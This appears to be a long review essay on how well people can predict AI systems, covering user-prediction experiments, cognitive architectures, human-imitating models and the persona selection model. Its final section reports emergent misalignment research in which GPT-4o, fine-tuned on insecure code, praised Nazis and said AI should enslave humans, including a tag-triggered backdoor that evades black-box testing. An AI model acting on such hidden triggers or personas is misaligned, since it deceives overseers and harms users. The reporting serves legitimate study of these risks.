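People with little experience of an AI system tend to predict its behaviour from what they know about other people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed this using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its errors were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. But participants expected it to do worse on the harder ones, though difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected their predictions about another person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, although here both failures were equally informative about its ability.

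Dreyfuss and Raux found no link between how hard people find a problem and the model's errors, whereas Zhou and colleagues found a strong one. One likely reason is that the school mathematics problems used by Dreyfuss and Raux varied much less in difficulty than Zhou and colleagues' additions, which ranged from one digit to 100 digits.

In their next experiment, participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person and giving it to an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The problems were of two types, labelled by colour:

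| | Person's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy is to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. If there are equal numbers of each, this succeeds 72% of the time, while giving everything to the AI succeeds 66% of the time. But someone who assumes that problems that are hard for people are also hard for the AI will think that if it beats people on hard problems, it must beat them on easy ones too.

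The researchers gave one group an AI with a name and a typing effect, and described its behaviour as if it were a person's. They presented the same AI to another group as a "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the second. More of the second group chose the best policy (73%, compared with 55% of the first). Making the AI seem more human made people worse at predicting it. This is evidence against giving a machine a human appearance, but the experiment did not test a system that actually thinks like a person.

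Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with about 900 parents and expectant parents, using real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable. For example, a person asked which brand of car seat to buy might misunderstand and explain where in the car to install it, but would be unlikely to recommend a brand of baby food. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust in Dewey, and 39% of them asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the strange mistakes put some people off a useful tool. But strange mistakes are also easier to notice. Anyone can see that a recommendation for baby food doesn't answer a question about car seats, whereas a plausible wrong answer may go unnoticed.

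People also overestimate how closely an AI's choices will match their own. In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine choices about money and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though participants did not know this. Any prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice earned 10 cents. These are four of the results:

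| Decision | People's own choices | Their predictions for the AI | GPT-4o's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Share who cooperate in a game that rewards betrayal | 57% | 51% | 10% |

For all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Participants also expected the AI to share their own preferences, such as generosity or caution.

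In September 2025, the researchers asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices. Their average prediction was only about four tokens too high when the stranger received double, while the first group's prediction for GPT-4o had been 31 tokens too low. Both groups based their predictions on their own choices to about the same extent. The second group was more accurate because other people chose much as they did. This supports part of the case for human-like design, since the first group's predictions would have been nearly right if GPT-4o had chosen as people do.

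However, an AI that becomes only somewhat more human-like could leave its users worse off, as He and colleagues show with a mathematical model. In a simplified example, a user who decides without any research suffers an average loss of 1. If the AI decides, the loss is the square of the distance between its choice and the one the user would have wanted. The user always thinks this distance is half its actual size.

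If the true distance is 2.1, the user imagines 1.05, expects a loss of about 1.1, and decides alone. The developer then improves the AI, reducing the distance to 1.9. The user now imagines 0.95, expects a loss of about 0.9, and hands the decision over. The actual loss is 3.6, so the improvement has led the user to trust the AI before it is good enough.

### Do experience and explanations help?

Experience clearly helped in the game with Marvin, where players saw the result of every choice and Marvin's errors followed a simple rule. But in the mathematics experiment, many people still held a mistaken view of the AI after 60 rounds of feedback. He et al. found no evidence that people who used AI more often made better predictions. However, their participants reported using it only about two days a week on average, and someone who uses a chatbot to write emails learns little about how it would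 divide money.

Explanations have a mixed record of helping people judge AI advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), more than 1,500 people made decisions with advice from an AI. When the AI explained its advice, people did better if the advice was right and worse if it was wrong, so there was little overall gain. None of the explanations worked significantly better than showing how confident the AI was. The explanations apparently made people more willing to agree without helping them recognise mistakes. An explanation can be persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong, so to predict failures, users need information that helps them tell good advice from bad.

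### Whether models know what users expect

A reply can also surprise a user because the model has misjudged what they want. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, studied this using 12,000 real chatbot conversations. People rarely say everything they want in their first message, so the researchers extracted expectations from later messages in which users corrected or clarified their requests. They found an average of 2.91 expectations per request, many of them about whether the answer was practical or followed the user's instructions.

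The researchers then showed six models only the first message and asked them to predict what the user would expect. Even with ten guesses, the best model predicted only about 40% of the expectations. When GPT-4o answered the requests, its replies scored an average of 2.72 out of 5 for meeting users' expectations. The other five models were small open models with up to about nine billion weights, so the results don't show what the best current models can do.

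The 40% figure may also understate how well models do in ordinary use. Li and colleagues counted only expectations that users raised after seeing an answer, which tend to be the ones the answer failed to meet. Users would usually not mention an expectation that the chatbot had met at once. Some users may also have thought of a request only after reading the reply, in which case no model could have found it in the first message.

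The experiment measures how well models predict people, so it doesn't directly test whether people can predict models. Still, it suggests one reason models surprise users. If a request leaves out most of what the user wants, the model has to fill in the rest, and the user may not realise that anything was missing.

### What short, paid tasks can show

Most of these experiments paid strangers a few dollars for a short session. The participants who judged pairs of questions took a median of 12 minutes, and those who predicted GPT-4o's choices took 13 minutes on average. Experiments like these are useful for isolating causes. For example, Dreyfuss and Raux randomly assigned people to the human-like AI or the black box, so the difference in presentation is the most likely reason the two groups chose differently.

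Short tasks are much weaker evidence of how well people can predict a system they know. An accountant who has used the same software for a year has seen many of its mistakes and has a strong reason to remember them. The people who predicted GPT-4o's choices had not seen any of its earlier choices. They also had little at stake, and some may have asked a chatbot for help, since 11% copied text from the page at least once. Without this group, the predictions were even further from GPT-4o's choices.

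These experiments also tested predictions of only single answers or choices, whereas the user of an agent has to anticipate a series of actions. If a person could predict each action with 95% accuracy, and their errors were independent, they would predict every step of a 20-step task correctly only 36% of the time. They might not need to foresee every step, but they would need to foresee the harmful ones. Someone who asks an agent to free up storage space may never consider that it could delete another team's files.

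## Experiments with cognitive architectures

Conjecture closed before anyone tested its Cognitive Emulation, but researchers have been writing programs based on models of human thought for more than four decades. A cognitive architecture stays the same across tasks, and a modeller adds the knowledge needed for each one. The two best-known architectures are ACT-R, which psychologists use mainly to explain human behaviour, and Soar, which its developers use mainly to build capable AI agents.

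### How ACT-R and Soar choose an action

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes a structure that the two architectures share. Working memory holds the current situation and the system's goals, and a separate long-term memory holds facts. Skills are if-then rules whose conditions refer to the contents of working memory. In each cycle, the system finds the rules that fit the situation, selects one action and carries it out. The action may change a goal, request a fact from long-term memory or start a movement. In models of people, one cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, or about 1,200 choices a minute.

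In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) built a standard teaching example in both architectures. An agent eats if it is hungry and drinks if it is thirsty, and if it is both, it should eat first. In ACT-R, the modeller arranges this by giving the eating rule a higher utility, a number that reflects how likely the rule is to achieve the goal and how much effort it takes. ACT-R then adds random noise to each utility and picks the rule with the highest total. If the eating rule's utility is 0.5 higher and the noise setting has its usual value of about 0.5, the agent eats first only 73% of the time.

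Soar lets the modeller state outright that eating is better than drinking. If its rules don't settle what to do next, Soar reaches an "impasse". It then treats the choice as a new problem and can store the solution as a new rule. A Soar agent may therefore behave differently the second time it meets a situation. ACT-R also learns new rules, but it has to learn a rule several times before using it.

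ACT-R's working memory has only a few slots, while Soar's has no size limit. Laird notes that the lack of a limit makes complex agents easier to build in Soar, but also makes Soar less likely to reproduce the effects of people's limited short-term memory.

### The chance of recalling a fact

ACT-R gives every stored fact an activation, *A*, which is higher if the system has used the fact often or recently, or if the current situation is strongly associated with it. The system recalls the fact if its activation, after the addition of random noise, is above a threshold, *t*. Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, give the probability as

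1 / (1 + exp((*t* − *A*)/*s*))

where *s* is the amount of noise. Suppose activation is 0.5 above the threshold and *s* is 0.25. Then (*t* − *A*)/*s* is −2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the chance of recall is 1/1.135, or about 88%.

The formula also predicts what happens when conditions change. Stocco, Rice and colleagues (2023), in *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory*, explain that each past use of a fact leaves a trace that fades with time. In the basic version of the theory, the part of activation that comes from past use is

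ln(*a*₁^(−*d*) + *a*₂^(−*d*) + …)

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the times since each use, and *d* is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. If every use becomes four times as old, the sum halves and activation falls by ln 2, or 0.69. Twice as many uses of the same ages would raise it by the same amount.

| Change to the example | *A* − *t* | *s* | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 88% |
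| Every past use is four times as old | −0.19 | 0.25 | 32% |
| Twice as many past uses | 1.19 | 0.25 | 99% |
| Noise at its typical setting | 0.5 | 0.4 | 78% |
| No noise | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

All of these predictions are about rates, so even someone who knew the formula and every setting could not say whether the next recall will succeed. The best possible score on the unpredictability measure from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105. That is slightly worse than the 0.09 for Scattered, the imaginary invoice reader whose failures follow no visible pattern.

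In 1994, Lebiere, Anderson and Reder deliberately added random noise to activation in ACT-R so that it would make the mistakes people make when they solve simple algebra problems while remembering a string of digits. The resulting pattern of errors was similar to people's. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a memory for language models that borrows ACT-R's idea of activation purely as an engineering approximation. It lets developers set the noise to zero, which makes recall less human and therefore more predictable.

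Copying people can also mean copying poor decisions. In one experiment, people repeatedly guessed which of two buttons would light up. One button lit up 90% of the time, so the best strategy was to choose it every time. Like many people, Anderson and colleagues' model sometimes chooses the other button. After enough practice, it would choose the more likely button 86% of the time and so guess correctly on about 79% of trials instead of 90%.

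### Fitting old data and predicting new behaviour

ACT-R's account of memory fits laboratory results well. In one experiment, people spent ten days practising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". They recognised sentences faster with practice, but more slowly if the person or place also appeared in other sentences. The model's recognition times correlated with the measured times at 0.986.

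But Anderson and colleagues call most such results "postdiction", because researchers adjust the model to fit data they have already collected. In this case they estimated two settings from the data, although the correlation did not depend on those settings. A modeller can also adjust a model by choosing which facts and rules to include. Anderson and colleagues wanted models that could predict behaviour in advance, since an army that trains with simulated soldiers can't stage a real war first to collect data.

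Stocco and colleagues report that an individual's rate of forgetting stays stable across sessions and materials, and that researchers have used this rate to predict how well a student will answer test questions after studying.

### Simulated pilots and teammates

TacAir-Soar, a program that flies military aircraft in a combat simulator, was an ambitious early test of a cognitive architecture. Its developers interviewed experts in flight tactics and turned their knowledge into rules. Early versions flew against expert human pilots in limited simulations. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the program then flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a continuous 48-hour training exercise in 1997.

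This is good evidence that the simulated pilots could do the job. Testing whether people could predict them would require a different experiment, in which participants forecast a simulated pilot's next move before seeing it. Realism is also a poor guide to predictability in combat, because a realistic enemy pilot will try to surprise the trainee.

Ustun, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations*, argue that cognitive architectures make simulated people easier to validate. If earlier studies have compared the architecture with human behaviour, developers can concentrate on checking the knowledge they have added for the task. But that knowledge can make up most of the system. In TacAir-Soar, it covers more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested over ten levels deep, according to *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*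 (2011). Even if the architecture models human memory accurately, the tactics in those subtasks could still be wrong.

Ustun and colleagues also list Soar and ACT-R models of helicopter pilots, an airliner taxiing at an airport, and characters in US Army training. They think these models showed the potential for realistic behaviour, but point out that none could learn or reason with probabilities, abilities they consider essential for adapting to new environments. This weakens the case for human-like design, which relies on people being able to predict a system in untested situations.

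Other researchers put an ACT-R model in a team with people. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three-member teams that controlled a simulated drone and communicated by text. The pilot was the model in some teams, a human beginner in others, and an experienced experimenter in the rest. Teams with the model did as well overall as those with a beginner, but dealt with individual targets less efficiently. The experimenter's teams did best.

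People may not treat such a system as a person even if it behaves like one. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, told some participants that their third teammate was a person in another location and others that it was a synthetic agent, although it was a person in both cases. In preliminary observations, participants who were told it was synthetic tended to ignore it and to send it terser messages. Someone who ignores a teammate has little chance to learn its habits, and may not think to ask what they would do in its place.

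### Language models inside a cognitive architecture

Unlike agents built from hand-written rules, a language model can discuss almost any subject, but it has no fixed procedure for remembering and deciding. Many recent designs combine the two approaches. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, by Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), sets out a general plan for such agents. The agent has a working memory and separate long-term stores for facts, experiences and skills. Some of its actions are internal, such as recalling a fact or reasoning about it, and others affect the outside world. In each cycle it proposes possible actions, evaluates them and carries one out. The plan is a way to describe and design agents, so it doesn't show that they think like people or that people can predict them.

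Agents that use the vocabulary of older cognitive architectures may work quite differently from them. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) points out that ACT-R links what enters working memory, how long recall takes and which action is worth taking, while software agents often handle these separately. An agent might therefore have a component labelled "working memory" but still remember what a person would forget.

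*NL2GenSym* (2025) uses a language model before the system runs, to turn ordinary-language descriptions into rules for Soar. A person could read those rules in advance, but reading hundreds of them would not necessarily show how they interact.

*CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products, uses Soar to control its decisions and queries a language model only when Soar reaches an impasse. Soar's learning mechanism can then turn the answer into a rule. The first answer may be hard to predict, but Soar can then apply the stored rule the same way every time. If the answer was wrong, the system will repeat the mistake consistently, much like Patterned, the invoice reader that always fails on handwriting, but a developer can find the faulty rule and delete it.

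### COGENT

The most detailed recent test of a hybrid comes from Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*. COGENT simulates a person using a computer, so that designers can try out an interface without recruiting users. It is based partly on ACT-R and has five modules, several of which rely on the language model GPT-5.4:

1. Observation takes a picture of the screen.
2. Cognition picks out what the simulated user notices, recalls relevant knowledge and interprets the situation.
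3. Control judges progress, updates states such as frustration, and decides whether to continue, rest, ask for help or give up.
4. Action Reasoning chooses one action.
5. Execution carries it out with the mouse or keyboard.

Researchers can edit the simulated user's memory, traits and states separately, or replace a module. In one demonstration, COGENT had to open a file manager from a row of unfamiliar icons. It needed six attempts with an empty memory and one when the researchers supplied knowledge of the icons. In another, COGENT needed a report that was unavailable at first. With low initial frustration, it tried again and succeeded, but with high initial frustration it asked for help after one attempt. Each demonstration is a single pair of runs that the researchers selected during development, so it can show that an edit can change behaviour but can't establish how often that happens.

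A broader test used 1,208 actions that people had taken during 100 computer tasks. COGENT predicted 59.8% of them exactly, while an agent using the same language model and prompted to act like a human user predicted 53.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 3.0 to 9.2 percentage points. After each prediction, the test continued from the situation the person had actually reached, so COGENT's mistakes could not build up as they can when a system imitates people over a whole task.

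In a second test, the agents carried out 43 tasks themselves, so mistakes could build up. The researchers compared the order of the agents' actions with people's, scoring identical sequences 0 and completely different ones 1. COGENT's average distance from people was 0.511, compared with 0.612 for the prompted agent. But COGENT also used more computation. When the researchers let the prompted agent make five proposals at each step and choose among them by vote, its distance fell to 0.532, which was not significantly different from COGENT's. COGENT still came closer to people in how often it used each type of action. There is no such comparison with equal computation for the 59.8% result, so some of that advantage may come from extra calls to the language model rather than from the architecture.

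COGENT's internal states were less accurate. The researchers compared seven of them, including effort, frustration and sleepiness, with ratings by 42 people. COGENT largely reproduced which pairs of states were more closely related than others, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but the strength of the relationships was off by 0.40 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. The states also didn't predict behaviour as they did in people. People under more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, while COGENT tended to switch more, though not by a statistically significant amount. These results come from one simulated run. A researcher who sees high time pressure in COGENT's records therefore can't yet expect it to behave as a person under that pressure would.

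### Predicting people and being predictable to them

COGENT's main results show how well a machine predicts people, which is also the aim of much of the wider field. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior Part II*, want AI to understand what people do and predict their choices so that the two can work together. Laura Hiatt, Anthony Harrison and Greg Trafton (2011) designed a robot with a similar ability, using an extended version of ACT-R. When a person did something unexpected, the robot simulated different beliefs the person might hold to find the most likely reason. People considered it a more natural and intelligent teammate than robots that ignored the unexpected action or only pointed it out. The experiment did not test whether people could predict what the robot would do.

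A machine that predicts people well may still be hard for people to predict, like a chess program that foresees and exploits its opponent's mistakes. COGENT should be easier to predict, because it also acts as its model predicts a person would. But even a perfect copy of a computer user would be only as predictable as that user. In the 43-task test, the average distance between two people doing the same task was 0.344, so people who expected others to work exactly as they would themselves would often be wrong about individual actions.

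No published experiment seems to test whether a cognitive architecture makes an AI system more predictable to people. Such an experiment would be easy to design. Participants could see a screen and a task, and earn money for correctly guessing the next action of either COGENT or an ordinary agent of equal ability. He et al. used a similar method to study people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices about money.

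### Can people verify the modules one by one?

Another argument for cognitive architectures doesn't depend on people using their own minds as a guide. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), their separate modules and clear interfaces allow people to "inspect and verify each component independently". The paper also acknowledges that experts have had to build most of them painstakingly by hand, and that the architectures explain only a few psychological phenomena in narrow tasks.

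Verification can establish much more than testing if the component is simple enough. Ganeriwala and colleagues use the puzzle of measuring two litres with a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug. The jugs have only 24 possible combinations of whole-litre contents. A program called a model checker can explore every state the rules allow and either prove that the system always reaches two litres or find a case in which it gets stuck in a loop. A run of successful trials can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

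Ganeriwala and colleagues translated three toy models by hand into a form that a model checker can read, but did not run the checker. They also left out ACT-R's random recall and Soar's rule learning, so a proof about the simplified models may not apply to the originals. For example, the hungry and thirsty agent always eats first without noise, but an ACT-R agent with noise sometimes drinks first. Ganeriwala and colleagues also describe work by Langenfeld and others that automatically checks ACT-R models for defects such as deadlocks, where the model gets stuck.

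A language model has far too many possible inputs and internal states to be checked in this way. If one module is a language model, people can read the messages that go in and out of it, but they can't verify how it will respond to every message. The messages may also be misleading. When COGENT was searching for the file manager, the written description of its fourth action named the correct icon, but it clicked on the web browser. Emptying the memory store also doesn't remove what GPT-5.4 learned in training, so COGENT may still recognise an icon that the simulated user is not supposed to know.

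Chi and colleagues also tested whether changing a module has the effect its name suggests. They made five changes and measured how often COGENT still predicted the human action exactly:

| Version of COGENT | Exact predictions |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.3% |
| Can use the whole screen, not just what it noticed | 58.3% |
| Keeps no working memory between steps | 56.9% |
| Forms no intermediate intentions | 58.7% |
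| Considers only actions suggested by visible controls | 53.1% |
| Does not assess the result of its previous action | 53.6% |

Only the last two results differ reliably from the unchanged version. The drop for visible controls came mainly from invalid outputs, and disappeared when the researchers compared only steps where neither version had a technical error. The test began with no stored knowledge or personal traits, and all versions could see recent screenshots and actions, so memory may matter more in longer tasks. In this test, though, a developer who inspected the memory module and found nothing wrong would have learned little about what COGENT would do.

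Designers can put simple rules around an opaque module. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024) describes "safety shields", which check each action that a learned system proposes and block unsafe ones. A shield could help people rule out some actions, even if they can't predict which action the system will take. But its rules need accurate information. For example, a rule against deleting other teams' files works only if the files' owners are correctly identified. If a language model identifies the owners, its mistakes can make the shield fail.

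The same difficulty affects any system assembled from verified and unverified parts. Suppose engineers prove that a drone's control rules will never cause a collision if its vision module reports every nearby aircraft. The proof is useful because it defines exactly what the vision module has to do. But if that module is a neural network, they still have to test how often it misses an aircraft, and the proof doesn't reduce the number of trials they need.

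Parts that work properly can also fail in combination. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* considers agents that divide a task into subtasks, as TacAir-Soar does. While working on a subtask, an agent may make an assumption based on the current situation and keep it after the situation has changed. For example, a simulated pilot might choose a heading because an enemy aircraft is alone, and hold that heading after a second appears. Each rule was correct when the pilot applied it, so checking the rules separately would not reveal the problem. The paper's solution is to have the architecture keep assumptions consistent with the situation, so that developers don't have to foresee every such conflict.

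Even a proof about the whole system might not cover what a user wants to know. If a model checker proves that a robot will always measure out two litres, its owner can rely on the result without knowing which jug it will fill first, but someone working beside its moving arm would also need to know the order.

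## Evidence from systems trained on human behaviour

Developers can also make a system human-like by training it on records of what people did. This takes a great many examples, but no cognitive architecture or theory of how people think. Chess suits this approach because people have played more than a billion games online, and the records show every move and both players' ratings.

### Chess programs that copy people

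Strong chess programs don't play like people, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) found that weakening one made it easier to beat but no more human. The study compared 15 versions of Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, each of which searched to a different depth, and counted how often each version chose the move a human player had made. The strongest version matched people's moves most often at almost every skill level, even among fairly weak players. Leela, a program modelled on AlphaZero, matched human moves more often than Stockfish did, but its accuracy hardly changed with the players' skill, so no version of it resembled players of a particular skill level.

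Their own program, Maia, has the same type of neural network as Leela, but they trained it to predict the next move in human games instead of to win games against itself. Maia picks the most likely move without calculating ahead. It has nine versions, for players rated from 1100 to 1900, each trained on about 12 million games, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). For each level, the researchers tested Maia on another 10,000 games, leaving out the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per level.

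Each version of Maia was most accurate on players near the rating it had trained on. For players rated 1100, Maia matched more than 50% of moves and Stockfish matched about 35%. At higher levels, where people find more of the best moves, Maia's lead over the other programs shrank to about five percentage points. The lowest result for any version of Maia on any group of players was 46%, which equalled the highest result for any version of Stockfish or Leela.

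These figures measure how often Maia correctly predicts people's moves, but they also indicate how well people could predict Maia's moves from their own. If Maia and players rated 1100 choose the same move in half of all positions, a player at that level who guesses that Maia will make the move they would make themselves will be right about half the time. The same guess about Stockfish would be right about 35% of the time. Copying people therefore makes the program noticeably easier to predict, but the player will still be wrong about half the time. The researchers did not ask players to make such guesses, and players might improve with practice.

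Players with the same rating often choose different moves, which limits how well any single program can match them all. *Matilda* (2026) reports that further training on one person's games raises Maia's accuracy for that person by four or five percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. Maia is also more consistent than the people it copies. If 60% of players choose the right reply and the rest make various mistakes, a program that always plays the most common move will play the right one every time.

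*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess program that copies people's moves, how long they think and when they resign. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie's playing strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points. A 49-point advantage gives an expected score of 57%, so the games were close. However, a well-matched opponent can still make moves that people don't expect.

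Cooperation is a better test. In 2024, Karim Hamade and colleagues studied it using versions of chess in which two partners share one side. In one version, a coin toss before each turn decides which partner moves. Programs designed to suit a weaker partner did better than a conventional program that was stronger at ordinary chess, because they avoided positions that their partner would mishandle. However, the weaker partners were chess programs standing in for people.

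### Driving agents that stay close to human driving

An agent that only copies human drivers crashes too often, because its small errors build up. An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator can become skilful, but may pick up habits that other drivers don't expect. In 2024, Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky combined the two methods. Their agents practised in simulated traffic with copies of themselves, and lost points for driving unlike people. In simplified form, each agent tried to maximise

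driving reward − *λ* × difference from human driving

The difference is between the probabilities that the agent and a model of human drivers give to each possible action. The agent ignores human habits if *λ* is zero and copies the human model, including its mistakes, if *λ* is very large. A small penalty was enough, and the human model needed only 30 minutes of recorded driving.

The agents reached their destinations 93% of the time, left the road 3.5% of the time and collided 3% of the time. They also drove more like the people in the recordings than agents trained without the penalty did. A 3% collision rate in scenes lasting only a few seconds would be far too high for a real car, but Cornelisse and Vinitsky built these agents to act as traffic in simulators, where developers can test self-driving cars.

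The researchers placed the agents among replays of real journeys to estimate how well they would coordinate with human drivers. Agents trained with the penalty coordinated better with the recorded cars, especially in scenes where drivers had to react to each other. This is only indirect evidence, because a recorded car cannot respond to an agent and no human driver had to anticipate what the agents would do.

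### Centaur and its critics

Marcel Binz and colleagues copied a much wider range of human behaviour with Centaur, a language model they described in *Nature* in 2025. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, the open language model Llama 3.1 on this text. They held back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

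If a model gives probability *q* to the choice a person actually made, its error on that choice is −ln *q*. The average errors and the typical probabilities they correspond to were:

| Model | Average error | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Cognitive models designed for particular experiments | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

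Centaur also predicted people's behaviour better than plain Llama did when the researchers gave a familiar task a new cover story, added a third option to a two-option task, or used logic problems unlike anything in Centaur's training.

Critics soon found that Centaur sometimes behaved unlike a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a test where people recall about seven, and could produce reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks, or replaced them with an instruction to always give the same answer. A person would have followed the new instruction, but Centaur often kept predicting the original participants' choices, and did so better than the specialised cognitive models.

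This suggests that Centaur partly relied on shortcuts. Its input included the person's earlier choices, and someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, whatever the task. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur without this help by having it generate whole sequences of choices on its own. Its behaviour then differed systematically from people's. Centaur can therefore predict a person's next choice very well and still simulate people poorly. Predicting Centaur's own behaviour by imagining a human participant would often give the wrong answer.

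### How closely ordinary models match people

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how human-like language models are without this kind of special training. They gave 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, the same instructions and questions that people had received in 258 experiments on everyday reasoning. The questions covered topics such as who is to blame for a bad outcome, what somebody believes and how objects will move.

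For each experiment, the researchers calculated *R*², the squared correlation between the average human answers and the model's average answers. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly. They also compared one half of the human participants with the other half, to see how high a score was realistic:

| Material | Best model | Humans compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
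| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Like a match rate, *R*² is the same in both directions, so it also measures how well human answers predict a model's. Suppose someone forecasts a model's answers by applying the best straight-line rule to the average human answer to each question in an experiment. With an *R*² of 0.59, their typical error would be √(1 − 0.59), or 64%, of the error from guessing the model's overall average every time. With an *R*² of 0.93, it would be 26%. Human answers are therefore a useful guide to current models, but a much better guide to other people.

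These models are also an inconsistent guide to human behaviour. The same model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another, even when both came from the same paper. An experiment's topic only roughly indicated how close the match would be, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's was worst on physical reasoning. Larger models matched people more closely, but the match improved much more slowly than performance on mathematics and coding tests.

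Wu and colleagues found no sign that the models differ from people because they are better at the tasks. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people scored 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini's answers matched people's more closely in the experiments where it did better relative to them. The experiments did not include conversations or tasks in which an early choice affects later ones, so they provide little evidence about agents.

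A high score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't show that a model is human-like. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks of common sense and social understanding. On average, participants' answers agreed with the official ones 69.7% of the time, so a model with a perfect score would disagree with a typical participant on about 30% of the questions. Ying and colleagues also argue that human-like reasoning would make AI easier to predict, but their study did not test this.

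### The persona selection model

*Maia-2* (2024) describes Maia's successor, a single network trained on 169 million games by players of all levels. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that changing the rating given to the network as input changes how it processes the same position, and can change the move it chooses, although its weights stay the same. This lets one network imitate players of different levels.

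Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the behaviour of AI assistants in a similar way. The three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their theory has two parts:

1. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text by all sorts of people and fictional characters. To predict what a character will say next, the model has to represent that character's beliefs, aims and moods, so it learns to simulate many personas.
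2. Post-training selects and refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character.

To predict an AI assistant, a user should therefore ask what its character would do. People misjudged GPT-4o's choices about money by asking what they themselves would do. The user first needs to get to know the assistant's character, just as a cautious person can predict a reckless friend only after getting to know them.

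On this theory, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If a certain kind of character would be likely to give the answer in the example, the model shifts towards that character. In the language of probability,

new odds = old odds × (chance that character A would give this answer ÷ chance that character B would)

Suppose the odds are 49 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious, and the model then trains on an answer that an honest character would give 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. The odds fall by a factor of 50, to about even. Real training does not follow the rule so neatly, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not support a strict version of it.

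Some odd behaviour fits the theory well. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody would have trained it to say this, but a human shopkeeper might say something similar. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that there were 38 US states.

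### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

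Training on secure code did not have this effect. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular tag appeared in the request. That model misbehaved on unrelated questions only when the tag was there. Hidden triggers like this make black-box testing unreliable, because a tester who didn't know about the tag would have seen nothing wrong.

Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility towards humans and the praise of Hitler. The team did not ask them to forecast how often the model would misbehave. Still, the researchers studied such systems for a living, so ordinary users would have had little chance of predicting the result.

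The persona selection model offers an explanation. A programmer who secretly puts security holes in other people's code is probably malicious, or at least careless about harm, and might also give harmful advice about other things. Training on such code makes the Assistant more like that kind of person.

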